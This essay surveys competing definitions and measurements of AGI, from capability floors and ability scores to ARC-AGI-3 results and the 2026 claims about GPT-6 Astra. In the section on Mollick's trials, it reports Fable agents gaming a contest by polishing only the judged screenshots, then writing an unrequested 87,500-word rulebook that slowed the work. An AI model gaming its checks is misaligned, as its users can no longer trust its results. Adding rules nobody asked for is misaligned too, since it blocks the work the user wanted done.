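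A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues classed the leading chatbots as "Emerging AGI" because they judged them Competent at short essays and simple programming but Emerging at most other tasks. They thought that "Competent AGI" came closest to most earlier definitions, and that OpenAI's standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work was nearer to "Exceptional AGI". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses "AGI" to mean Competent AGI, and predicts that the first such system will already be superhuman at many tasks.

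#### "Most tasks" and "every task"

Morris and colleagues expected that a system would have to pass a very high percentage of tasks at a given level, but probably not 100%, because individual people are also inconsistent yet still generally intelligent. They did not choose a percentage or list the tasks.

The Competent level is a true minimum only if a system must reach it on 100% of tasks. If the requirement is 90%, the system can fail completely at the other 10%, even if those tasks all depend on one important ability, such as remembering what happened yesterday. Morris and colleagues also wrote that one can show a system is not AGI at a given level simply by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. That fits a strict minimum better than a rule that allows some failures.

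Other researchers have objected to the two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed grading generality by the breadth of tasks an AI agent has mastered. One of their higher grades requires success across most human cognitive domains. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a response to "Levels of AGI" treating generality as either present or absent. A two-column grid cannot show a system's progress from a few dozen kinds of task to a few thousand.

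In their 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues restated the levels of AGI as "a floor of capability above which spikes rise". This sounds stricter than "most tasks", although they still did not say how many exceptions to allow. The new wording makes clear that a system at the human level need not resemble a person, since its floor could be Competent while its strengths were far beyond anyone's. Morris and colleagues would therefore report a jaggedness index alongside the floor.

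They think a system whose floor is only Emerging is less likely to change society much, because even a brilliant mathematician needs some memory and planning to put the mathematics to use. But they accept that a very uneven system with the right strengths could transform society long before it reached AGI. The floor is therefore a clearer guide to how general a system is than to how large its effects will be.

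### Ten abilities from the study of human intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Unlike "Levels of AGI", it lists the abilities required. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that it replaces a vague "wide range" of tasks with ten specific abilities.

The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed through more than a century of factor analysis of human test scores. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it to some extent.

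Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of their ten broad abilities 10 points out of 100 and divided those points among narrower abilities. A system with all 100 points is AGI. These are their results for two OpenAI models:

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explaining how the Cold War ended | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
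| Mathematics | Solving a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answering questions about a long video | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without making any up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
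| Auditory processing | Transcribing a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting to an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The examples illustrate the tasks but are not a fixed test. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time, which makes it harder for a company to train a model to pass. But two graders may disagree.

More than half of GPT-5's gain came from mathematics, reasoning and hearing. The model also missed points that are easy to overlook. In memory retrieval, for example, it got four of the six points for recalling ideas fluently but none of the four for avoiding false statements.

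The zero for long-term memory storage means that neither model could keep learning from experience. A person who agrees on a new balance sheet format on Monday can use it on Friday, but GPT-5's internal settings did not change after training, so it began each session without what it had learned in the last one. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, argued that ordinary engineering could probably close all the other gaps, but that memory storage would take a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model with a score above 95 by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. In a note on a later repost of the article, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

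#### Scores for newer models

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website, although GPT-5 is now several generations old. The lack of a current score made it easier to disagree about whether a newer model was AGI. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced on September 6 that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, a co-author of the 2025 definition, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

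One cannot infer Astra's score from its most impressive results. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so solving open research problems would not raise Astra's score above GPT-5's. Any gain has to come from abilities on which GPT-5 was weak, and there are signs that Astra still had gaps in two of them. It was still far behind people on Guo and colleagues' questions about everyday scenes. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, judged that Astra could teach itself during a set of puzzle games but did not retain what it learned after the session. Neither finding can replace grading the model on the ten abilities.

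#### The average and the floor

The total of 57 is an average, while the definition of AGI is a floor. To see how much this matters, treat each ability as a score out of 100, so that GPT-5's 7 points for reasoning become 70%. There are then at least three ways to summarize the ten scores:

average = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀) / 10

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀)^(1/10)

minimum = the lowest of the ten scores

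The geometric mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses, but less and less as the weakness gets worse. Because it multiplies the scores, a single zero makes the whole result zero. The last two rows of this table are hypothetical:

| | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage | 60 | 54 | 30 |
| GPT-5 with memory storage left off the list | 63 | 58 | 30 |

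The average is the better record of progress because it measures how much of the list a system has covered. The minimum measures only the worst gap, so it is the better test of whether anything is missing. GPT-5's average was about twice GPT-4's, but both had a minimum of 0%. If GPT-5 had scored 30% for memory storage, its average would have risen by only three points, but its minimum would have risen from 0% to 30%.

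Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an average rewards specialization and overstates how general a system is. He uses a family of means that includes all three summaries:

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and for very large negative values of p, it approaches the minimum. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

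He also reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but that figure depends heavily on how he handled the zero. Any zero makes a geometric mean zero, so he replaced it with one millionth. With the scores in the table of abilities, this gives about 15%, while replacing the zero with 1% would give 39%. His combined measure depends less on this choice, but a single zero still lowers it sharply. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would average 90% but have a combined score below 40%.

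Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90 but has no long-term memory, which they compare to a person with amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. Because the ten abilities have equal weights, any total up to 90, including 57, is possible with a zero on one ability. Above 90, a total of T means that no ability is below 10T − 900, so every ability is at least 50% at a total of 95 and 100% at a total of 100. Khoja's forecast of a score above 95 therefore also implies that every ability will be above 50%.

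The minimum also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5 scored 60% on auditory processing, with full marks for recognizing speech, two-thirds of the marks for its own voice, and zero for rhythm, musical judgment and distinguishing the sounds within words. Hendrycks and colleagues score 47 of these narrower abilities, and GPT-5 got zero on 18 of them, so its minimum would still be zero even if its memory were perfect.

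### Ten faculties and a human sample

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, as Morris does, proposed a different list of ten abilities. They argued that earlier attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, did not cover all of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people.

Eight of their ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the basic faculties at once. General knowledge and reading, previously separate entries, now fall under memory and perception respectively. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed for every faculty, but they leave it off the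 list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

They propose to test systems in three steps:

1. Give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be "held out", which means that they have never been public and so cannot be in the system's training data. An independent organization should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to the sample of adults described earlier, who all have at least an upper secondary education.
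3. Work out, for each faculty, what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

A system that scores below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness and is likely to struggle with some real-world tasks. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties to do well in many real-world settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample on any of them. Burnell and colleagues do not say which of these levels should count as AGI.

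The 99th percentile would be harder to measure as well as to reach. In a sample of 1,000 people, only ten are above it, so a few unusually good or bad performances could move the threshold. Even a large sample would not contain the full range of human ability, so Burnell and colleagues would want further evidence before drawing conclusions from such a result.

Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools. A model that saves notes in a file and reads them the next day could get credit for remembering. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and want to measure the underlying ability. Burnell and colleagues recognize that a system that looks up historical dates online is demonstrating search, not memory, so they would decide test by test which tools to allow and give the human participants the same ones.

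So far this is a plan. The profiles that Burnell and colleagues show are of imaginary systems, and they say that good tests are still lacking in large parts of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. The three versions compare as follows:

| | Levels of AGI | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of abilities | None | Ten abilities | Ten faculties |
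| Comparison group | Adults who have the relevant skill | A well-educated adult | Representative adults with upper secondary education |
| Required level | 50th, 90th or 99th percentile | Full marks | Median or 99th percentile |
| Exceptions allowed | Some | None at a score of 100 | None |
| Systems graded | Approximate levels for 2023 systems | GPT-4 and GPT-5 | None |

### The choice of abilities and weights

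Critics can reasonably ask why an AGI needs these abilities and not others. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that equal weights are only one of many reasonable choices. GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 66 if knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted double, and fall to 50 if working memory, memory storage and vision did.

A floor avoids this problem because it has no weights, but it is more sensitive to what is on the list. Adding an ability can lower a system's floor but never raise it, so whoever draws up the list can keep any system from qualifying by adding something it does badly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related concern that "Levels of AGI" has no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks, and that these decisions remain linked to Google DeepMind, which has its own systems to grade.

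The best reply is that the lists come from research on people, most of it done before there were large language models to promote or criticize. The lists also agree on much of what matters, including reasoning, perception, memory and the requirement that a system keep learning after its training ends. GPT-5's most serious weakness would have shown up on either list. Speed and musical judgment are more open to dispute, and a system that failed only on those would be a borderline case.

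Both lists leave out things that machines can do and people cannot. This hardly matters if AGI means having at least the breadth of human ability, because extra abilities are then welcome but unnecessary.

### Whether human tests work for machines

Psychologists have shown that their tests predict how people do at school and at work. A model could get the same score for different reasons, and the score might then predict nothing about what else it can do. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) suggests that applying Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to language models may be a category error. It hypothesizes that scores from human tests will correlate little with how well the models perform.

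The available evidence is against the extreme version of this idea. The models that did best overall on the patient tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted were mostly those that did best on ordinary benchmarks, although this was not true of the visual pattern puzzles.

The same test can measure different abilities in people and in AI models. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known reasoning test, people choose the shape that completes a pattern. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models in 2025 did worse than most people when they were given the puzzles as images. When the models were given written descriptions of the same puzzles, their scores rose by 15 to 40 points and they did better than most people. The image version was largely a test of vision for these models, although it mainly tests reasoning in people with normal sight. A grader could therefore have mistaken a model's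 poor vision for poor reasoning.

"Levels of AGI" offers a possible defense, that AGI should depend on what a system can do and not on how it does it. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a model's "working memory" resembles a person's, as long as the model can do the tasks. This answers the objection only for the tasks on the test. People who use a planning test want to know whether a system can plan a wedding or a factory, so they need evidence that the test predicts such abilities in machines. Morris and colleagues accepted in 2023 that researchers would have to check human tests for this before using them on computers. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to link the faculties they list to real-world performance.

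### Which people set the line, and how many would pass

Whether a model meets the minimum can depend on which people it is compared with. Most adults cannot program, so a model that writes a simple working program beats the median adult, but to be Competent as *Levels of AGI* defines it, the model has to match the median programmer. *From AGI to ASI* equates "Competent AGI" with the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which is a lower standard for any skill that few people have learned.

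The "well-educated adult" is more capable than an average person. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents someone highly proficient who has mastered everything on the list, and that a college degree would not be enough. They do not report scores for a sample of people, so it is unclear how many adults would score 100, or even 90.

A rough estimate for Burnell and colleagues' standard assumes that scores on the ten faculties are normally distributed and that any two of them have a correlation of 0.5. The formula from the previous section then gives a first component with 55% of the variance, within the 40% to 60% that Krakauer considers usual for people. Under these assumptions, a person is equally likely to be above the median on any number of faculties from zero to ten, so one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten. Only about one in 100,000 would be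 above the 99th percentile on all ten.

A critic could conclude that the definition is too strict. Ten out of eleven people would fall below the median on at least one faculty, and no one doubts that they have general intelligence. Allowing one exception would help only a little, because only two people in eleven would be above the median on at least nine faculties.

Supporters of a minimum level can reply that they want to know when a machine has the breadth of people in general, not which people are intelligent. They can argue that a machine at least as good as the typical person on every faculty would not need human help where most people could manage alone. This standard is coherent but more demanding than the phrase "median human level" suggests, because a system that met it would be more consistent than about nine out of ten adults in the sample.

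## The view that uneven systems can already be general

If requiring a minimum level on every faculty would exclude about ten adults in eleven, evenness may be the wrong requirement for generality. Some researchers and commentators hold that a system is general if it can do a wide enough range of things well enough, even if it has serious gaps. An excellent lawyer may be very bad at reading maps and unable to hold a tune, but nobody concludes that her intelligence is narrow. Despite her uneven abilities, she can do many more kinds of things than a pocket calculator, which is not general because it beats everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else.

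Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig took this view of the language models of 2023 in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared the models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable by today's standards. It could follow instructions in sequence, repeat them and choose between them, so people now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The comparison illustrates how a machine can be general long before it is fast or reliable. However, computer scientists know exactly which kinds of instruction make a computer general-purpose, and nobody has a similar list for intelligence.

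### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in *Nature* that AI systems already have general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes the main steps:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
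2. People have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues set aside the view that nobody does.
3. There is no exact threshold, but there are clear cases. People have general intelligence and calculators lack it.
4. We credit other people with intelligence because of how they talk, behave and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. No single test settles the matter, and the same should apply to machines.
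5. The best AI models provide stronger evidence of this kind than we ask of individual people.

It follows that these models have general intelligence. The word "almost" in the first step allows for jaggedness, though Chen and colleagues do not say how many tasks a system may fail.

For the fifth step, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that leading models had already reached the expert level. They do not require the superhuman level, because hardly any people reach it.

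The same principle of fairness is behind several of their answers to standard objections:

| Objection | Answer from Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Language models have no model of the world | Having one only requires predicting what would happen if circumstances were different |
| They do not set their own goals | An oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent |
| They have no bodies | People would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio |
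| They make things up | People also have false memories and state them confidently |
| They need far more examples than a child does | A chess master who took ten years to reach a level is as good as one who took a year |

The answer about false statements is convincing, at least against the view that errors alone rule out general intelligence. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objected in a comment on the post that models make different kinds of mistakes from people. That is a good reason to check models' work differently, but it doesn't show that their abilities are narrow.

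The answer about bodies is weaker. Daniel Story, another commenter, pointed out that it conflicts with the definition in the first step, because some human cognitive tasks involve controlling movement. Chen and colleagues could avoid the conflict by counting only non-physical tasks, as "Levels of AGI" does.

The answer about goals does not address Will Conner's more demanding suggestion that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals when its situation changes and pursue them flexibly. The oracle example shows that something can be intelligent without doing this, but not that it would be *generally* intelligent. The chess example has a similar gap. The slower learner may play equally well but would take longer to learn another game, which matters to anyone who equates generality with learning.

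The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputed the fourth step. In principle, a large enough table of prepared answers could pass any typed test, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin concluded that it matters how a system produces its answers, and that knowing someone is human is legitimate evidence about how they produce theirs. His argument is a serious problem for inferring intelligence from behavior alone, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know how wide a range of work a system can do.

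*Turing cycles* (2026), a critical reply to the article, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Nearly every adult has general intelligence in the everyday sense, including many who could not do most skilled jobs. People usually expect more of AGI, such as the ability to take over a large share of human work. The *Nature* argument supports the claim that AI has general intelligence in the everyday sense much better than the claim that it is AGI.

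### Mollick's trials of Fable 5.2

In his November 2026 post, Mollick set a standard closer to that second sense. He asked whether Claude Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's newest model, was as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer, and he answered "almost". This standard excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

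In one test, Mollick asked Fable to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six games that ran on the first try.

He also asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sales representatives which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped before the business opened, partly because some of the infrastructure it needed did not exist yet,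 so the test showed only that Fable could plan a business.

The gaps in taste were clearest when Mollick asked Fable to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the result, and neither did other AI models. He thought the work would have taken people months. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. Fable also explained the rhythm and wording of poems confidently without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but identified none of them without prompting.

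凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese report on the same post, describes a larger project in which teams of Fable agents built animated 3D worlds. They made 328 in two days, but the quality varied, and three teams had separately made a whirlwind of animals. Mollick told Fable to stop building and polish what it had. The agents turned this into a contest in which a new version of a world had to beat the old one on 12 fixed screenshots, and the teams soon learned to improve only those views. The lead agent banned this and introduced stricter rules. Within 12 days, the agents had written a rulebook of 204 sections and about 87,500 words that nobody had asked for. Approving one new world took about a day, and output fell from hundreds of worlds a day to about ten. Mollick then had Fable set up another team as outside consultants, and output recovered to more than 30 a day.

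Mollick pointed out that people build bureaucracies too, and he accepted that his vague instruction had started this one. He was more concerned that the AI reviewers only looked for faults and patched them. None of them checked whether the work as a whole had become too long, repetitive or dull. Similarly, a research paper on entrepreneurship grew to 182 pages because Fable added another analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything.

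These trials by one expert are better evidence of the model's breadth than of its level of performance. Mollick chose the tasks, judged most of the results himself and knew that an AI had produced them. No human experts did the same tasks for comparison. A handful of projects also can't establish how a model does on "most" intellectual tasks. His observations about the model's judgment are still useful, because the same weakness appeared in projects as different as a poetry course and a set of 3D worlds. They also fit Hong's finding that the model did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee.

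The weakness helps to explain the "almost". Experts need to know when their own work is not good enough, so a model that often lacks this ability will fall short of them on many tasks. In April 2025, Mollick used "Jagged AGI" for models whose errors were often much simpler. By November 2026, he no longer thought that simple errors and hallucinations were the main problem. He called the new phase exciting but wondered, "a bit anxiously", how long it would last.

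### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

Two months earlier, two technology executives had made the claim without the "almost". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces a report of a September 3 press briefing at which Greg Brockman welcomed journalists to the AGI era. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might one day see Astra as the model that marked its arrival. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once had in the company's agreement with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He was more direct in an interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

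Three days later, Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, in a reply to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data center in Texas. The Next Web (2026) noted that he used the same post to advertise the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train Astra. Kahn (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that Huang had already made the claim in March. According to TechSpot, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw then. His commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, though it doesn't make him wrong.

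The AGI Society, which has its own journal and conference on AGI, points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a threshold. The paper therefore compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the years, but warns that none of them is generally accepted.

Astra's clearest success was on ARC-AGI-3, where it usually needed fewer actions than the typical person, but ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models for both Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can converse like a person, and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot account for. Astra has not been directly tested on other abilities that researchers consider part of general intelligence.

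Some proposed tests are not suitable for a language model on its own. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes the "coffee test", often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Astra would need a robot to attempt it. Whether needing a robot counts against Astra depends on whether AGI includes physical tasks.

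OpenAI's standard, outperforming people at most economically valuable work, is also hard to apply. According to EconoTimes (2026), the company published no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, but neither score measures how often it would outperform a person at paid work.

The AGI Society also warns against crediting Astra with what other systems have done. Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. Only the formalization and verification are evidence of what Astra can do, although the proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do.

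### How many gaps are too many

The main objection to this view is that almost any capable system can be called "general despite some gaps" if nobody says how many gaps are allowed. People have used "AGI" or "Jagged AGI" for the chatbots of 2023, o3 in 2025, and Astra and Fable 5.2 in 2026, although these models differ enormously in ability. It is also unclear what evidence would count against the label. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. If he is right, a supporter of the label can count those failures as permitted gaps.

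Chen and colleagues' point about clear cases is only a partial answer, because Astra is a disputed case. We can recognize a mountain without knowing the exact height at which a hill becomes one, but that does not settle disputed cases.

A more convincing answer is to set the limit in advance. A system could count as general if

(number of tasks on which xᵢ ≥ tᵢ) / n ≥ q

where xᵢ and tᵢ are the system's level and the required level, as before, n is the number of tasks on the list and q is the share of them that the system must pass. If q is 1, this is the strict minimum from the previous section. Any lower value allows some gaps but still makes it possible for a system to fail. Existing definitions differ in how clearly they specify each part:

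| | List of tasks | Required level | Share required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities | Well-educated adult | All |
| Marcus and Brundage | Ten named tasks | Successful completion | At least 8 of 10 |
| Chen and colleagues | Human cognitive tasks | Able to do the task | "Almost all" |
| Mollick | Intellectual tasks on a computer | Most human experts | "Most" |
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Better than people | "Most" |
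| Huang | None given | None given | None given |

The clearest limit on gaps in a general system's abilities comes from Gary Marcus, a critic of the 2026 claims. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. So even a skeptic can accept an uneven system as general if the limit is fixed beforehand. A fixed limit would also keep critics from changing the standard later. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he helped write one definition of AGI and then answered Huang with these ten tasks, several of which look closer to superintelligence.

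A standard that allows gaps can still exclude most adults. Under the assumptions used earlier for Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, only three adults in eleven would pass a rule that allowed two gaps, which means being above the median on at least eight faculties. If the rule allowed five gaps, five adults in eleven would still fail. To include nearly all adults, as Chen and colleagues intend, a definition must therefore lower both the required level and the number of faculties on which a system must reach it.

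The choice of list can matter as much as the limit. Fable's poor sense of when its work is good enough would be a single gap on a list of abilities, and a rule that requires eight out of ten would allow it. But if the list were made up of long projects, the same weakness could make Fable fail most of them.

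## The view that generality is the ability to learn new tasks

Testing a system against a list of abilities or projects measures what it can already do. François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI tests, thinks this is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by building in their own knowledge of the task or by giving the system enough training data. If so, a capability profile mostly reflects where developers have put their effort, and it is likely to be uneven.

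Chollet's extreme example is a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies that move. With enough entries, the program could play the game very well, but it would be no better at learning other tasks. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

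Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines, because nobody is born knowing how to play chess. Someone who plays well must have used a general ability to learn the game and could have learned many other things in the same way. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played well because its programmers had worked out how a machine could play well. Chen and colleagues held that a chess master who took ten years to reach a level is as good as one who took a year. Chollet thinks a measure of intelligence should capture precisely that difference in learning time.

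### Chollet's definition

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, over a stated range of tasks. In outline:

intelligence = average over tasks of (skill gained × difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

"Difficulty" here means how far the situations a system has to handle differ from those that it or its developers have prepared for. A complicated sum is not difficult in this sense for a system that has seen thousands like it. Chollet makes the terms precise with algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so researchers can only approximate the measure with tests.

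Suppose two systems reach the same level at a new card game, and each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 90. The totals are 20 and 100, so the faster learner is five times as intelligent on this task, although the two would score the same on a test of skill. If its developers had instead given the faster learner 100 units of knowledge, so that it played well without any practice, its total would also be 100 and it would have no advantage.

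On this definition, a jagged profile is compatible with a single scale. Suppose two people are equally good learners, but one has studied law and the other medicine. Neither would be better in both fields, but they would be at the same point on a scale of learning ability, and placing them there would not require deciding how much weight to give law and medicine.

Chollet's formula needs weights for the tasks to be learned because it averages over them. Chollet accepts that the choice of tasks is subjective. He treats general intelligence as a matter of degree within a chosen range, and he considers it unsound to aim for AGI in any absolute sense. The choice matters because a system could learn board games quickly and languages slowly. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022) comes close to assuming that a system that learns one thing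 efficiently learns everything efficiently when it concludes that greater intelligence, in Chollet's sense, is also more general intelligence.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, also doubts that efficient learning is all people ordinarily mean by intelligence, though it accepts it as one manifestation. A mathematician of 60 may learn new subjects more slowly than she did at 20 but solve problems she couldn't have solved then, and few people would say she had become less intelligent. Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when the task is known in advance and the only goal is to do it. His definition is more useful for predicting how a system will handle work that nobody prepared it for.

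### How ARC-AGI-3 tests learning

ARC Prize considers a system AGI if it can learn everything that people can learn, just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026, tests this with turn-based puzzle games that have no stated rules or goal. A player must experiment to learn how the game works, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. The games require only basic knowledge that people seem to be born with, so facts learned from books should help very little.

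ARC Prize gave the games to about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and found that people could solve every game. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. This is a somewhat stricter standard than the performance of a typical person, because it excludes players who got stuck.

Actions stand for the "experience" in Chollet's formula. Counting actions leaves out thinking, which can be expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 in total, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried. It also leaves out all experience from before the game, including a model's training and a person's childhood. Leaving out this earlier experience is reasonable only if the games are really new to both. Developers can train models on similar games, and outsiders cannot tell how much of a high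 score comes from that training.

The first results were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores in September.

#### Which of Astra's scores measures the model

With ARC Prize's standard harness, which keeps only a model's own notes, Astra scored at most 62.7%. It reached 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses the record when a game runs long. ARC Prize tested both at six settings for how much the model reasons:

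| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness made much more difference than the amount of reasoning. With the adapter, Astra did better at its lowest reasoning setting than at any setting without the adapter.

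OpenAI had raised the issue before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning retained, while no leading model had got past the first level in the official setup. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standard setup without company-specific settings keeps the comparison between models fair. It now publishes both kinds of score.

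The 99.9% score is better for comparing Astra with people, because the human players remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The standard harness makes the model start each move with only its notes. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The lower score, 62.7%, is also useful because any current model runs out of room for its full reasoning on a long enough job and has to rely on a summary or notes. The score is therefore a sign of how well Astra selects what to write down.

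#### What Astra did in the games

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that leading models either fail to learn how a game works or, once they have learned it, play about as efficiently as people. It had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even when they eventually succeeded.

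Astra's notes suggest how it learned. For each game, it invented a shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote small programs for particular games. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. The runs with code measure the model and its software together, whereas ARC Prize's human players had no such tools.

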